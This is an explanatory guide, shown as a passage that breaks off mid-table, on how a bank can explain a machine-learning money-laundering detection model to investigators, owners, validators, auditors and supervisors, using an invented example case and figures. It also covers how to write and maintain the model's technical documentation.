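# Explaining AI systems to different audiences: technical documentation and explanations for operators

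## What it means to explain one AI system to several audiences

An organisation that uses an AI system usually has to explain it to the staff who act on its results, the managers who answer for it, and the people who check the organisation's work. What counts as an explanation depends on what each group has to do next. Banks are a good example because many now use machine learning (software that developers fit to past data instead of writing its rules by hand) to look for money laundering, and all three groups can end up dealing with the same result.

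A bank's model for detecting money laundering has given a customer, K, a score of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank's system has put K on a list for human review. The investigator who opens the case wants to know what in K's account caused the high score and where to look first. The model's owner, the manager who answers for its results, is less concerned with K than with which kinds of money laundering the model finds and which it misses. A validator, who works for the bank but independently of the developers, checks whether the model is sound by asking what data the developers used, whether someone else could reproduce the results, and how the model behaves on unusual customers. An auditor looks for evidence that the bank did what it documented, for instance that someone reviewed K's case and that the score came from the model version the validator had approved. The supervisor,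 the public authority that oversees the bank, asks whether the bank has its money-laundering risk under control, which depends on more than the model.

### How a bank monitors transactions

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority, AMLA (2026), describes ongoing monitoring as keeping customer information up to date and watching transactions over time to detect suspicious activity. Only the watching of transactions concerns K. The Dutch Banking Association's 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, describes how Dutch banks do this. Customers make far too many payments for staff to read, so an automated system checks payments after they are made and raises alerts. Analysts review each alert and judge whether the behaviour has a plausible explanation. If they cannot reasonably exclude money laundering or terrorist financing, the bank must file a report with the Financial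 Intelligence Unit, the national body that receives such reports. The unit analyses the report, adds its own information and passes what it finds suspicious to law enforcement.

An alert can come from a rule or from a model. The white paper's example of a rule is an alert for every cash deposit above €10,000. Anyone can understand such a rule, and its alerts hardly need explaining. But a rule typically applies a fixed limit to one kind of behaviour, so it flags many customers who have an innocent reason, such as a market trader paying in the week's takings. It can also miss a scheme that spreads over several kinds of behaviour.

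A model combines many inputs, called features, into one score. One feature might be the total cash a customer deposited in a week. Developers fit a "supervised" model to past cases with known results, or labels, such as whether the bank reported a customer. The Dutch Banking Association concedes that there is no gold standard for these labels. This matters to anyone who has to explain a score, because a model fitted to past reports measures how closely a customer resembles those the bank reported before, rather than whether the customer launders money.

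Banks use models at two points in the sequence. In triage, a model scores the alerts that rules have already raised, and the system closes the low-scoring ones without manual review. In alert generation, a model scores every customer in its scope, and the system raises an alert for each high score. Analysts at Dutch banks still take part in every decision to file a report. By default, the model gives them only a number, so someone has to produce the explanation separately.

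In the EU this is also a regulatory matter. AMLA consulted on draft guidelines for ongoing monitoring in June 2026. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, the draft lets a firm monitor by hand or by machine, provided that the monitoring is explainable, regularly tested, properly documented and proportionate to the firm's size and risk. A firm that uses AI should also be able to explain the role, functioning and outputs of its tools to the authorities. AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026 (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*).

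### The example model

K, K's bank, the model and all of the following figures are invented. The model generates alerts directly. It scores 1,000,000 customers each month, and the system raises an alert for every score above 0.90. That produces 2,000 alerts a month, or one for every 500 customers. Investigators review every alert, and the bank reports 300 of the customers (15% of the alerts) to the authorities. In the other 1,700 cases, the investigators find an acceptable explanation for what the customer did.

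K's score of 0.97 is easy to misread as a 97% chance of something. The score ranks customers in order of concern and is not the probability that the bank will report them. If it were, more than 1,800 of the 2,000 alerts should end in a report, because every alert scores above 0.90, but only 300 (15%) do. The share of reports may well be higher among alerts scored as high as K's, which the bank could check in its own records. Still, an investigator who sees 0.97 and doesn't know that only 15% of alerts lead to a report could take K for a near-certain case.

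The figures also don't cover the 998,000 customers who scored 0.90 or less. Some of them may be laundering money, but this model has sent none of them for review. The Dutch Banking Association describes how banks can estimate what a model misses by investigating a sample of customers from below the threshold. That estimate is central to the work of the model's owner and the validator, but it is of little help to the investigator reviewing K's file.

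### Why one text cannot answer every question

One thorough document doesn't suit every audience because their questions have different subjects. Even a good explanation of K's score contains nothing about the customers the model missed, and a full account of the training data and tests doesn't help the investigator understand K's case. The investigator needs the explanation of the score only while working on that case, whereas the account of the data and tests remains valid until someone changes the model.

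Wording is another obstacle. Developers may define a feature as the standard deviation of a customer's cash deposits, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. The validator needs that exact definition to recompute the feature when testing it, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether to ask K about a deposit. The Dutch Banking Association warns that poorly designed features can confuse and overwhelm analysts, and reports that some banks group related features under plainer names, such as abnormal cash patterns over the last three months. These names are too loose for the validator to test.

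People can also take in only so much of an explanation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites work suggesting that people can understand only up to about seven rules or nodes. Even if that number is only approximate, an investigator could not apply a complete description of a complex model to a case. An auditor has the opposite problem, because a short, readable explanation from the people who built the model is a claim, and it is of little use without records to check it against.

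Official bodies broadly accept that explanations should vary with the reader. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, recommends descriptions that suit the user's role, knowledge and skill level. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes between staff who use a system, people affected by its decisions, and auditors. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences, so organisations have to do this themselves. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews in the Netherlands, reports that some banks have done so.

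Organisations explain AI systems mainly through operator-level explanations and technical documentation. An operator is a person who uses an AI system's output to decide a case. At K's bank, this is the investigator. An *operator-level explanation* is what the organisation shows or teaches operators to help them understand and act on one output. It includes training, work instructions and the text on the screen. For K's investigator, it should include the 15%. *Technical documentation* is the written record of a system's purpose, data, design, tests, limits and changes. Validators, auditors and supervisors work from it directly, and a summary for managers should draw on it.

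Different readers need separate texts, but these have to be based on the same facts, and they can become inconsistent over time. If the developers remove a feature in March and the investigators' training material still describes it in June, the bank has two conflicting accounts of the same model, and at least one of them is false.

### Three distinctions

**Global and local explanation.** A global explanation is an account of how a model behaves over all its cases. A local explanation is an account of why the model gave one particular output. For the example model, a global explanation might rank the features by their average influence on the scores of all 1,000,000 customers, and a local one would list the features that pushed K to 0.97. The Dutch Banking Association illustrates the local kind with an invented alert that happens to have the same score as K's: cash paid in over the last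 three months accounts for 80% of the score, round amounts in the last month for 15%, and cash withdrawn in the last month for 3%. (Such percentages come from attribution methods, which assign each feature a share of the output.)

Inferring one kind from the other is risky. The association points out that a feature that captures rare behaviour may contribute little to the total number of alerts and still be highly relevant to an individual case. For example, payments to one country could sit near the bottom of the global ranking yet explain most of a single customer's score, so an investigator who knew only the ranking would look in the wrong place.

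Kuiper and colleagues propose separating explanations of the model from explanations of the AI system as a whole. The model turns inputs into a score, and the system includes the model and the data, people and procedures around it. A typical question about the model is how a given input leads to a given output. Typical questions about the system are how a bank designed the process and who is responsible for the quality of the data.

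Suppose a fault in the bank's software records each of K's cash deposits twice. The model correctly computes 0.97 from the doubled figures, and a local explanation correctly names cash deposits as the main cause. An explanation of the model would not reveal the error, because the error is in the data the model received. The alert threshold is also outside the model. K is under review because the score is above 0.90, a figure that people at the bank chose, presumably by considering how many alerts the investigators can handle and how much missed crime the bank will tolerate. The Dutch Banking Association also notes that a bank may have to present several models and tools together to explain fully how it deals with a risk, because one may cover what another leaves out.

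The ICO distinguishes between explaining an outcome and explaining the process that produced it, in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a specific decision in plain language. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. The ICO applies this distinction to data, among other things. The organisation explains an outcome by setting out which input data it used for that decision and where they came from. To explain the process, it describes how it collected the training data, how it assessed their quality and what it did about the problems it found.

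K's case has two outcomes, the score and the investigator's decision, and the ICO expects an organisation to explain the human judgement as well when a person plays a meaningful part in the decision. An explanation of the process would cover things such as who tested the model before the bank used it and who approved the threshold. Explaining the process can't replace explaining the outcome, or the reverse, because a bank can follow a careful process and still flag K for no good reason, and a correct decision about K doesn't show that anyone tested the model.

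Process and system overlap, and Kuiper and colleagues' question about how the bank designed the process could fall under either. But an explanation of the system describes what surrounds the model now, while an explanation of the process gives evidence of how people built, tested and approved the whole.

### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

Explainability has no settled definition, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect several official ones. US regulatory agencies define it in terms of how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's definition concerns whether the people affected by an outcome can understand how it came about. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, defines it as the degree to which a person can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A bank could therefore write a document that meets the first definition but not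 the other two.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues and NIST distinguish *explainability* from *interpretability* in opposite ways. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and they link it to why the model produced that output. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, or how it arrived at the output. NIST links explainability to "how" and interpretability to "why". The Dutch Banking Association treats interpretability as something a bank can achieve by applying explainability techniques to a model. NIST's definitions may change, because a revision of version 1.0 is in progress, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

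This section uses "interpretable" and "explainable" as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do. A small decision tree is interpretable, and therefore also explainable, because a person can follow it from branch to branch. A model too complex for anyone to follow is not interpretable, but people may still be able to explain its outputs to some extent by analysing its behaviour afterwards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat both properties as matters of degree, and whether a model has enough of either depends on the context and on who is assessing it. A bank that promises its supervisor an "interpretable" model would do well to write down which definition it means.

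## Working out who needs to know what

Before anyone starts writing explanations, an organisation can work out who needs which one by listing the people who deal with the AI system and recording what each person decides, what they have to answer for, what question they need answered, how much time they have, and what form of explanation would answer that question. The form comes last because it depends on the other items. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) observe in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that explanation methods developed without a particular reader in mind often make most sense to their developers.

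### Filling in the table

It is easy to leave people off the list. *Perspectives on Explainable AI in The Financial Sector*, a report from the Dutch central bank (DNB), offers nine kinds of stakeholder to start from. They include developers, managers, internal auditors and supervisors, but also the "explainer", such as a loan officer who has to pass an explanation on to a customer. Explainers need to know more than people who only have to satisfy themselves, because someone will ask them follow-up questions. At K's bank the explainer is the team coordinator, a senior colleague whom investigators consult when in doubt. K belongs on the list too, but EU law limits what a bank may tell customers about its monitoring, so the table below covers only the bank's staff and the people who check their work.

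The decision should be something a person does, such as choosing whether to close K's alert or report K, rather than a goal like understanding the model. Suresh and colleagues treat understanding and trust as long-term goals that people do not reach directly, and place below these goals objectives such as acting on an output, justifying an action or complying with a regulation. A bank can check whether an explanation helped an investigator justify closing an alert, but it would struggle to check whether it produced understanding.

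People are often accountable for only part of what they deal with. The investigator is accountable for the reason written in K's file, but not for the data the developers used to fit the model.

An explanation has to be short enough for the time an investigator has. Suppose K's bank employs 20 investigators who each work 20 days a month. The 2,000 alerts then come to five per investigator per day, or about 90 minutes each in a 7.5-hour day. The investigator also has to read K's transactions, consult other sources and write up the outcome in that time, which leaves a few minutes for the score.

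An explanation has to take a form that can answer the question. If the model owner wants to know which kinds of money laundering the model misses, an analyst has to look at the missed cases, or a sample of them, and judge which risk each belongs to. The owner might expect to find out from a list of the features behind the missed customers' scores, but the Dutch Banking Association rules this out because those scores are too low to reflect the customers' behaviour meaningfully.

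For the example model, the completed table could look like this. The times are as invented as the rest of the example.

| Person | Decides | Answers for | Question | Time | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Whether to close K's alert or report K | The reason written in K's file | What in K's account raised the score, and is there an innocent explanation? | 90 minutes for the whole case | Main feature groups behind the score, with the payments concerned; the 15%; work instructions |
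| Team coordinator | Which alerts go first, and to whom | Finishing the month's alerts on time | How much more urgent is a higher score? | An hour per monthly batch | Share of alerts that led to a report, by score |
| Developer | What to change in the model | Whether the model works as designed | Where does the model go wrong, and why? | Days or weeks | Code, test results, global and local explanations |
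| Model owner | Whether to keep using the model, and with what threshold | Crime the model misses and work it wastes | Which kinds of laundering does it find and miss? | An hour a month | Results for each risk, including a sample from below 0.90 |
| Compliance officer | Whether the design meets the bank's policy | That judgement | Does the model cover the risks it should? | A few days before approval | Description of what the model does; analysis of gaps |
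| Validator | Whether to approve the model | The approval | Is the model sound, and can someone else reproduce its results? | Several weeks | Full technical documentation, data and code |
| Auditor | Whether the bank did what it documented | The audit findings | Did someone review K's case, and did the approved version produce the score? | Weeks, often long after the event | Case files, logs and version records |
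| Supervisor | Whether the bank must change something | Oversight of the bank | Does the bank have its money-laundering risk under control? | Up to the supervisor | Documentation of the model and the system; single cases on request |

The last column also shows where one document can serve several people. The developer and the validator need much the same material, although the validator must be able to follow it without the developer's help. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, by Preece, Harborne and colleagues, goes further and proposes a single layered explanation from which each reader takes the relevant part. The bottom layer ties the explanation to the model's internal workings, the next justifies the output in meaningful terms, and the top refers to the policies the system should satisfy. K's alert could carry such a record, with the exact feature values stored underneath the plain names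 that the investigator sees. That would make it harder for the two accounts to become inconsistent, though someone would still have to write the wording for each layer.

### What Dutch banks and supervisors expected

There is little research on how banks make these choices in practice. Kuiper and colleagues spoke to 21 employees in 13 interviews. Seven interviews were with three of the largest banks in the Netherlands, and six were with two supervisors, DNB and the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets. The interviews covered consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering, and each bank took part in interviews on two of these topics.

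For money laundering, the first bank gave its investigators the features that had contributed most to each flag, which it computed with SHAP, a widely used method. Everyone else relied on technical documentation and internal processes for explanations. The second bank also showed its analysts the most relevant features, but separate quality assurance analysts assessed the quality of the model's output, so the analysts who worked on alerts generally didn't need explanations for that purpose.

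For money laundering, both banks considered the investigator or analyst the most important audience. But in consumer credit, one bank put its model developers first, and in credit risk the main audiences were the supervisor and the bank's own "first line", the part of the business that runs the activity. A bank therefore can't copy the table for one use of AI to another.

Kuiper and colleagues also listed ten types of information and asked which were relevant to supervisors. The supervisors marked all ten for every use. For money laundering, one bank marked four: the system's performance, the principles behind its design, how it was designed and tested, and how the bank handles feedback. It left out the reasons for a particular outcome, the data behind that outcome, the training data and the training of the people who give explanations. It also left out who had developed the system and who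 was accountable for it. The other bank marked nine types and rated the tenth, the people involved in development, as partly important.

This gap may mean less than it seems to. The banks were estimating what supervisors need, so their answers don't show what the banks themselves found useful. They also disagreed about consumer credit, where one bank marked six types and another marked all ten. Kuiper and colleagues, one of whom worked at DNB, suggest that the bank employees may have understood the relevant law differently from the supervisors. DNB adds that some of what a supervisor asks for may be ordinary supervisory information that has little to do with AI.

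Even so, a bank that prepares only those four types is taking a risk. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, report that internal auditors and external regulators at the bank they studied sampled clients and could ask for the explanation behind a single alert, which the bank had to provide to stay compliant.

### How liability moves the need for explanation

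Gerlings and Constantiou conducted 23 interviews between August 2020 and August 2021 at a European bank that was testing two ways of using the same kind of model. The bank ran all its transactions through 70 to 100 rules. A model then gave each alert from some of the simpler rules a risk score from 1 to 100.

In the first design, the system automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts without showing them to investigators, whose workload fell by about 20%. In the second, investigators decided every case. The system showed each alert's score as a high, medium or low priority, both to them and to the capacity planners who distribute the work.

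The two designs look similar, but different people were responsible for the closed alerts. Under automatic closing, the developers and data scientists were responsible. They already had a monitoring tool with detailed statistics on the model's performance, and they could examine the model with technical methods such as SHAP. The investigators were responsible only for the alerts that reached them. Many told the data scientists they would like to understand the model better, but the bank intended it to be invisible to them, and Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that they had limited need of an explanation. The table should record the explanations people need for their decisions, not every explanation they would like.

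Investigators write a comment giving the reason when they close an alert, but when the model closed one automatically, it left only a score. Auditors who asked about the alert later needed more than that. So did the case investigators, a more advanced team that combines several alerts about a customer and may have to include one that the system has closed. The developers' statistics did not help, because they described the model's performance and not the reason for closing a particular alert. One data scientist doubted that anyone could fully explain why the model closed some alerts and left others open.

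Showing investigators the score moved liability back to them, and they now needed an explanation because they had to interpret the number themselves. One investigator said the priority level influenced how they treated an alert "quite a bit". A capacity planner didn't know what the scores meant, and worried that investigators would lose time wondering why an alert had scored high. Gerlings and Constantiou recommend either removing the score from the investigators' screens or adding an explanation that relates it to the case. Auditors needed to see the model's reasoning under both designs.

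Gerlings and Constantiou studied one bank, and their evidence that the score biased investigators comes from what staff said. They did not compare decisions made with and without the score. But the point about liability doesn't depend on that comparison, because it follows from who makes the decision.

The same change would alter part of the table for the example model. Suppose K's bank decides to close the 400 lowest-scoring alerts each month without review. The investigators would have 1,600 left, and their row would stay the same. The model owner would now be responsible for 400 closures a month. If investigators would have reported 5% of those customers, the bank would fail to report 20 people a month even though no investigator had made a mistake. The owner would need evidence about that percentage, and the auditor would need a recorded reason for each closure. A bank should therefore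 review the table whenever it changes what happens after the model produces a score, even if the model stays the same.

### Closeness to the system, and trust

Gerlings continued this research at a European financial institution and in 2025 proposed that how people use explanations depends on how close they are to the system and what they are responsible for. Data scientists and investigators work closely with the system and come to trust it through familiarity. They use explanations to improve the model or to support a decision. Compliance managers and auditors are further from the system and use explanations mainly for oversight, documentation and regulatory compliance.

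People with the same job can differ in how close they are to the model. In the bank with two designs, investigators saw the model's output under one design but not under the other.

Gerlings also challenged the common assumption that explanations create trust. In the 2025 research, trust influenced whether and how people used explanations, but the explanations did not produce it. In the earlier interviews, Gerlings and Constantiou likewise found no lack of trust among investigators or capacity planners under either design, even though neither group had received much of an explanation. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems. One had never fully understood a system but had worked with it long enough to trust it. Others based their trust on the vendor or on what they knew about the training data.

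There is evidence on the other side. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, developed explanations for a carmaker's model that suggests how much the company should contribute to a customer's repair as goodwill. In a survey of 23 people who dealt with the model, the typical respondent agreed that the explanation had increased their trust in it. But the survey measured only self-reported trust. Haas and colleagues also think that involving these people in the design improved their attitude, so the explanation may not be the only cause.

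Both findings may be right for their own settings. The carmaker's staff were initially reluctant to rely on the model, whereas the bank's investigators welcomed anything that reduced their workload. It is safer to leave "build trust" out of the table's question column, because an investigator who takes a score of 0.97 for near-certainty already trusts it too much.

### Where role labels mislead

The table's rows carry job titles, and researchers have tried to reduce such lists to a few standard roles. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six:

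- creators, who build or own the system;
- operators, who give it inputs and receive its outputs;
- executors, who make decisions informed by it;
- decision-subjects, whom those decisions affect;
- data-subjects, whose personal data the creators used to train it;
- examiners, who audit or investigate it.

The scheme helps identify people whom a bank might forget. For instance, the past customers whose records went into the example model are data-subjects, though most of them have probably never thought of themselves that way.

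It is less good at placing the investigator. Someone who reads K's score and decides whether to report K seems to be an operator and an executor at once, which Tomsett and colleagues allow. In their example of a loan application, though, the employee who deals with the applicant is only an operator. Senior staff have already fixed the logic of the decision, so they count as the executors. K's investigator also works under instructions from senior staff. For a medical system, the researchers debated among themselves whether the executor was the doctor or the patient. The label has consequences, because they expect executors who are not also operators to get little from information about a model's inner workings. (K's investigator is still an operator in the sense defined earlier.)

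Broader groups avoid some of these problems but create others. Preece and colleagues use four: developers, theorists, ethicists and users. In their example of an insurance company, the "users" include the employees who operate the tool, the company's director and its clients, who need different explanations. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) also use four groups, but describe each by its goal and knowledge. The groups are developers, operators, validators and subjects. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, know a lot about their field and little about the technology. Validators, such as auditors and compliance officers, know a moderate amount about both. Dhar and colleagues warn against relying on professional titles, because people with different titles can have the same goal.

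The carmaker study shows that inferring what people need from their role, rather than asking them, can lead to mistakes. Haas and colleagues sorted their respondents into builders, breakers and consumers of the model, roles that Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) had identified in industry in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. "Breakers" covered managers, business specialists and reviewers. The researchers expected breakers to want a global view of how the model made decisions, but like the other respondents, they generally preferred to look at specific cases and draw conclusions from those. There were only six breakers, too few to say what managers want in general. Still, the researchers' expectation for the group had been wrong, and they concluded that it needed splitting.

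Hoffman and colleagues offer a reason why such predictions fail. Sixteen of their 18 interviewees had experience in more than one role. People in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way, and only about half of the interviewees always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Many preferred to try the system out or ask the engineers. The interviewees were mid-career and senior professionals with postgraduate degrees, so a newly hired investigator may well want more help. But the bank can easily add a contact for questions to the investigator's work instructions.

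Suresh and colleagues propose describing people's needs and knowledge separately instead of sorting people by role. A role label combines the two, so a reader might assume that only developers want to examine a model feature by feature, when an auditor with much less technical knowledge may want to do the same. Suresh and colleagues divide knowledge into formal knowledge, learned from textbooks and courses, instrumental knowledge, gained by using tools, and personal knowledge, gained from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting.

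Two investigators at K's bank show why this helps. They have the same role, make the same decision and need the same question answered, but one has spent ten years on cases involving cash businesses and the other started last month. The experienced one will see "abnormal cash patterns" and think of market traders, seasonal shops and the usual excuses. The new one needs instructions that list the common innocent explanations and how to check them. Neither has to know how the model combines its features. The validator does know this, but may know little about how market traders bank their weekly takings.

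Each way of sorting people helps fill in a different column. Sorting by role helps the bank find everyone who belongs on the list. The purpose of an explanation, meaning the decision and the question behind it, determines what it must contain. The audience's knowledge determines how to word it and how much to add. If the bank chooses the form of an explanation from the role alone, it skips the two steps most likely to reveal a mistake.

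### The Dutch Banking Association's version

The table below roughly reproduces the role table in the Dutch Banking Association's 2026 white paper. "Functional" documentation describes what the model does, and "technical" documentation describes how it does it.

| Role | Purpose of the explanation | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Understand why the system raised an alert, to analyse the possible risk | General functional documentation, detailed local explanations, work instructions |
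| Risk and model owners | Show how the model reduces risk, by clarifying when it does and does not raise alerts, overall and case by case | Detailed functional documentation, global and local explanations, monitoring in production |
| Compliance | Check that the model follows policy and meets its design requirements | Detailed functional documentation, analysis of coverage and remaining risk, global explanations, monitoring in production |
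| Developers, validators and regulatory authorities | Understand the model, its code and its expected behaviour technically | Detailed technical documentation, global and local explanations, monitoring in production, production code |

This is a good starting point for a bank, and it gives a purpose for every role. It also shows that owners need more than the overall picture, because they have to be able to account for individual cases so that an auditor can check them.

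The last row is the weakest because a developer, a validator and a supervisor can all read the same technical documentation but use it to make different decisions. The supervisors Kuiper and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know who was accountable for a system and how the bank trained the people who explained it, which the code doesn't show. Auditors have no row. The association describes the table as non-exhaustive and leaves room for each bank's own obligations and governance, so a bank can split the last row and add one for auditors without departing from the table. The table also has no columns for liability or time, so it would look the same whether the bank closed alerts automatically or showed investigators a score.

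### When to draw up the table

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), and the Global Risk Institute brought together regulators, banks, insurers and academics in a forum to discuss questions like these. According to OSFI's *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does*, all the participants agreed that the right level of explainability depends on several factors, including what needs explaining and who needs the explanation. *AI in Financial Services*, a summary of the forum's report by the law firm McMillan, adds model complexity as another factor.

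The last column is harder to fill in for more complex systems. An alert from a simple rule hardly needs explaining. When the alert comes from a model that combines many features, the investigator has the same question, but answering it takes attributions, plain names for the features and some training. As complexity grows, the bank may find that no available form of explanation answers a question well enough in the time a person has.

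It is better to work out who needs to know what before the developers build the model. OSFI's forum report, *A Canadian Perspective on Responsible AI*, recommends considering explainability at the start of model design and basing it on the use case. Something similar already happens in credit risk. One bank that Kuiper and colleagues visited used a simple statistical model with 10 to 15 variables to predict which mortgage customers would default. Its staff thought a more complex model might perform better, but they were reluctant to try one because they expected internal and supervisory approval to take a long time.

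## Writing the technical documentation and keeping it current

Technical documentation has to let people who did not build a model judge it, sometimes years later, when its developers have moved on. The Dutch Banking Association's *Technical Model Documentation* (2024) gives Dutch banks a nine-part baseline for documenting the models they use against money laundering. The association consulted the central bank, the markets authority and the data protection authority on the baseline, but each bank decides how to use it.

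### What goes into it

It helps to write the entries in the order in which the bank makes its decisions, because later entries depend on earlier ones.

**Purpose and excluded uses.** The documentation starts with the problem the model addresses, the customers it covers, how often it produces scores and what the bank does with them. The association's baseline also requires the documentation to describe when staff may not use the model. This is easy to forget because people building a model don't plan to misuse it. Suppose the lending department at K's bank hears that every customer has a risk score and asks to use it for loan applications. Even among customers who score above 0.90, investigators find an acceptable explanation for 85%. If the documentation ruled out credit decisions, the bank would reject the request before anyone refused K a loan.

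**Data and labels.** The bank lists every data source, defines the variables it takes from each, and records the quality checks and their results. It then states whether the data represent the customers the model will score. The label also needs a definition. According to the Dutch Banking Association's white paper, banks fit models to internal escalations, reports, or decisions to end a customer relationship, and a score means something different in each case.

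The definition also needs a date. Dutch banks currently report "unusual" activity, but from July 2027 EU law will require them to report "suspicious" activity instead. The association considers its methods equally suitable for both. Still, a bank that retrains its model in 2028 may combine cases that its staff judged by two standards, and a validator could easily miss this if the label were just "reported".

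Each feature needs a definition that a reader can understand with little help from the code. The white paper also recommends linking every feature to a money-laundering risk. For example, the number of cash deposits per week could be linked to structuring, in which a customer splits a large sum into small deposits to avoid attention. Features linked to no risk are candidates for removal, and removing them also reduces the personal data the bank processes. The model probably covers a risk badly if no features are linked to it, or only features that barely affect the score, even if the model's overall results are good.

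**Design choices and rejected alternatives.** The white paper discusses a choice between one general model for all risks and several smaller models for one risk each. A general model can pick up combinations of risks, such as structuring followed by transfers to a high-risk country, but the bank has less control over how well it covers any single risk. With separate models, investigators can see more clearly which risk caused an alert, but these models can miss combinations and take more work to maintain.

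The baseline requires test results for rejected models as well as for the chosen one. Suppose K's bank had also tried a much simpler model, which at 2,000 alerts a month found 290 customers to report, compared with 300 for the chosen model. The owner would have to defend using a model that is harder to explain to get ten more reports a month. That may well be justified, but a validator can't judge it without the simpler model's results.

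The developers record how they split the data into one set for fitting the model, one for tuning it and one for the final test. If a model scores individual transactions, all of a customer's transactions must go into the same set. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise the customer rather than the behaviour, and the test results will look too good.

The developers also record which measures they used and why. Accuracy, the share of all customers the model classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. If 300 of 1,000,000 customers deserve a report, a model that never raises an alert is 99.97% accurate. The white paper recommends reporting precision and recall at the chosen threshold. Precision is the share of alerts that were worth investigating (15% for the example model, if only reported cases count). Recall is the share of cases worth investigating that the model found, which a bank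 can only estimate once the model is in use. Because any result depends partly on which customers are in the data, the developers should repeat the test on different samples and report how much the results vary.

An entry on known limits is useful when it describes a specific weakness. "The model may not detect all forms of money laundering" is true of every model, so it doesn't help the reader. The baseline contains a better example, in which an invented bank compares a new model with its old rules over two years. The rules had led to 96 reports. The model found 93 of those cases and 16 new ones. A compliance expert found that two of the three missed cases had rested purely on information from outside the transactions, so the rules had caught them by accident. The third was a complex case with clear signs of money laundering. The team tried and failed to make the model detect it, documented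 the attempt and proposed accepting the miss, and the compliance committee approved the model. A later reader of such an entry can see which weakness to look for and who decided to accept it.

**Human oversight.** The baseline spreads this over governance, implementation and ethical considerations. It is better to have one entry that states who reviews the model's output, who may overrule it, who can switch it off and what would prompt them to. At K's bank, investigators could close an alert whatever its score, and the model owner could suspend the model and go back to rules. The white paper adds that people in these roles need the authority and training to intervene.

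The monitoring plan lists the people responsible, the date of each check, the measures, the size of any sample that staff must label by hand, and the times when the bank asks investigators for feedback. It also sets limits that prompt an investigation when crossed. The white paper warns against treating a crossed limit as proof of a fault, since a rise in cash deposits may only mean that shops are busy in December.

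**Change log.** The baseline puts the document's history and approvals at the front. For each change, the bank records what changed, why, who approved it, and the date and model version from which it applies. A list of the other texts the change affected is also useful, as the Boeing case below shows.

### A weak entry and a usable one

The white paper calls for clear documentation of the reasoning behind the alert threshold, with supporting analyses. A weak entry for the example model could look like this:

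> The alert threshold is 0.90. Business, compliance and data science experts chose this value after extensive analysis. It strikes a good balance between effectiveness and efficiency, and the team reviews it regularly.

All of this may be true, but nobody outside the team could check it. A usable entry would be longer:

> *Threshold:* The system raises an alert for every score above 0.90. This applies to model version 2.3 from 1 March 2026.
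>
> *Reason:* Our 20 investigators can review 2,000 alerts a month. In the test month, this threshold produced 2,000 alerts, of which 300 (15%) led to a report.
>
> *Alternatives:* A threshold of 0.95 would give 1,100 alerts and 220 reports. A threshold of 0.85 would give 3,200 alerts and an estimated 348 reports.
>
> *Basis of the estimate:* Investigators reviewed a random sample of 300 customers who had scored between 0.85 and 0.90 in the past year, and judged that 12 (4%) deserved a report. They did not contact these customers, so their judgements are less reliable than those in a full review.
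>
> *Accepted loss:* Each month, about 48 customers who score between 0.85 and 0.90 deserve a report but receive no review. Given the size of the sample, the number could be anywhere from 28 to 82. We have no estimate for scores below 0.85.
>
> *Approval:* The model owner approved this threshold on 12 February 2026, and the compliance committee approved it on 19 February 2026.
>
> *Next review:* We will review the threshold when the developers retrain the model, when the number of investigators changes, or when fewer than 12% of alerts lead to a report for two months in a row.

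The entry now gives readers enough information to disagree with the decision. Each investigator handles 100 alerts a month, so a threshold of 0.85 would require 12 more investigators to produce about 48 more reports, or four each, compared with 15 each for the present investigators. A manager might decide that the extra staff cost too much, and a supervisor might disagree. The coordinator and the investigators can also use the entry's figures, including the 15%.

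Its weakest point is the estimate, which is based on only 12 cases. The white paper warns that such samples tend to be small and that investigators often use a simplified process to review them. The entry discloses both problems and the gap below 0.85, so a validator doesn't have to find them.

### Annex IV and Article 13 of the EU AI Act

For "high-risk" systems, a legal category with its own list of uses, the EU's AI Act separates technical documentation from the explanation for users. The Act calls the company responsible for developing a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. A bank that builds a system for its own use can be both.

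*Article 11*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes into use and to keep it up to date. Its readers are national authorities and notified bodies, organisations that assess whether products meet EU requirements. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce. The Commission's *Annex IV* lists the full contents. The instructions for deployers are a separate document, and the Commission's *Article 13* sets out what they must contain.

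| Item | Annex IV: technical file | Article 13: instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider's name; system version and its relation to earlier versions | Provider's identity and contact details |
| Purpose | Intended purpose | Intended purpose |
| Design | Development steps, general logic, key choices and the reasons for them, trade-offs | No equivalent |
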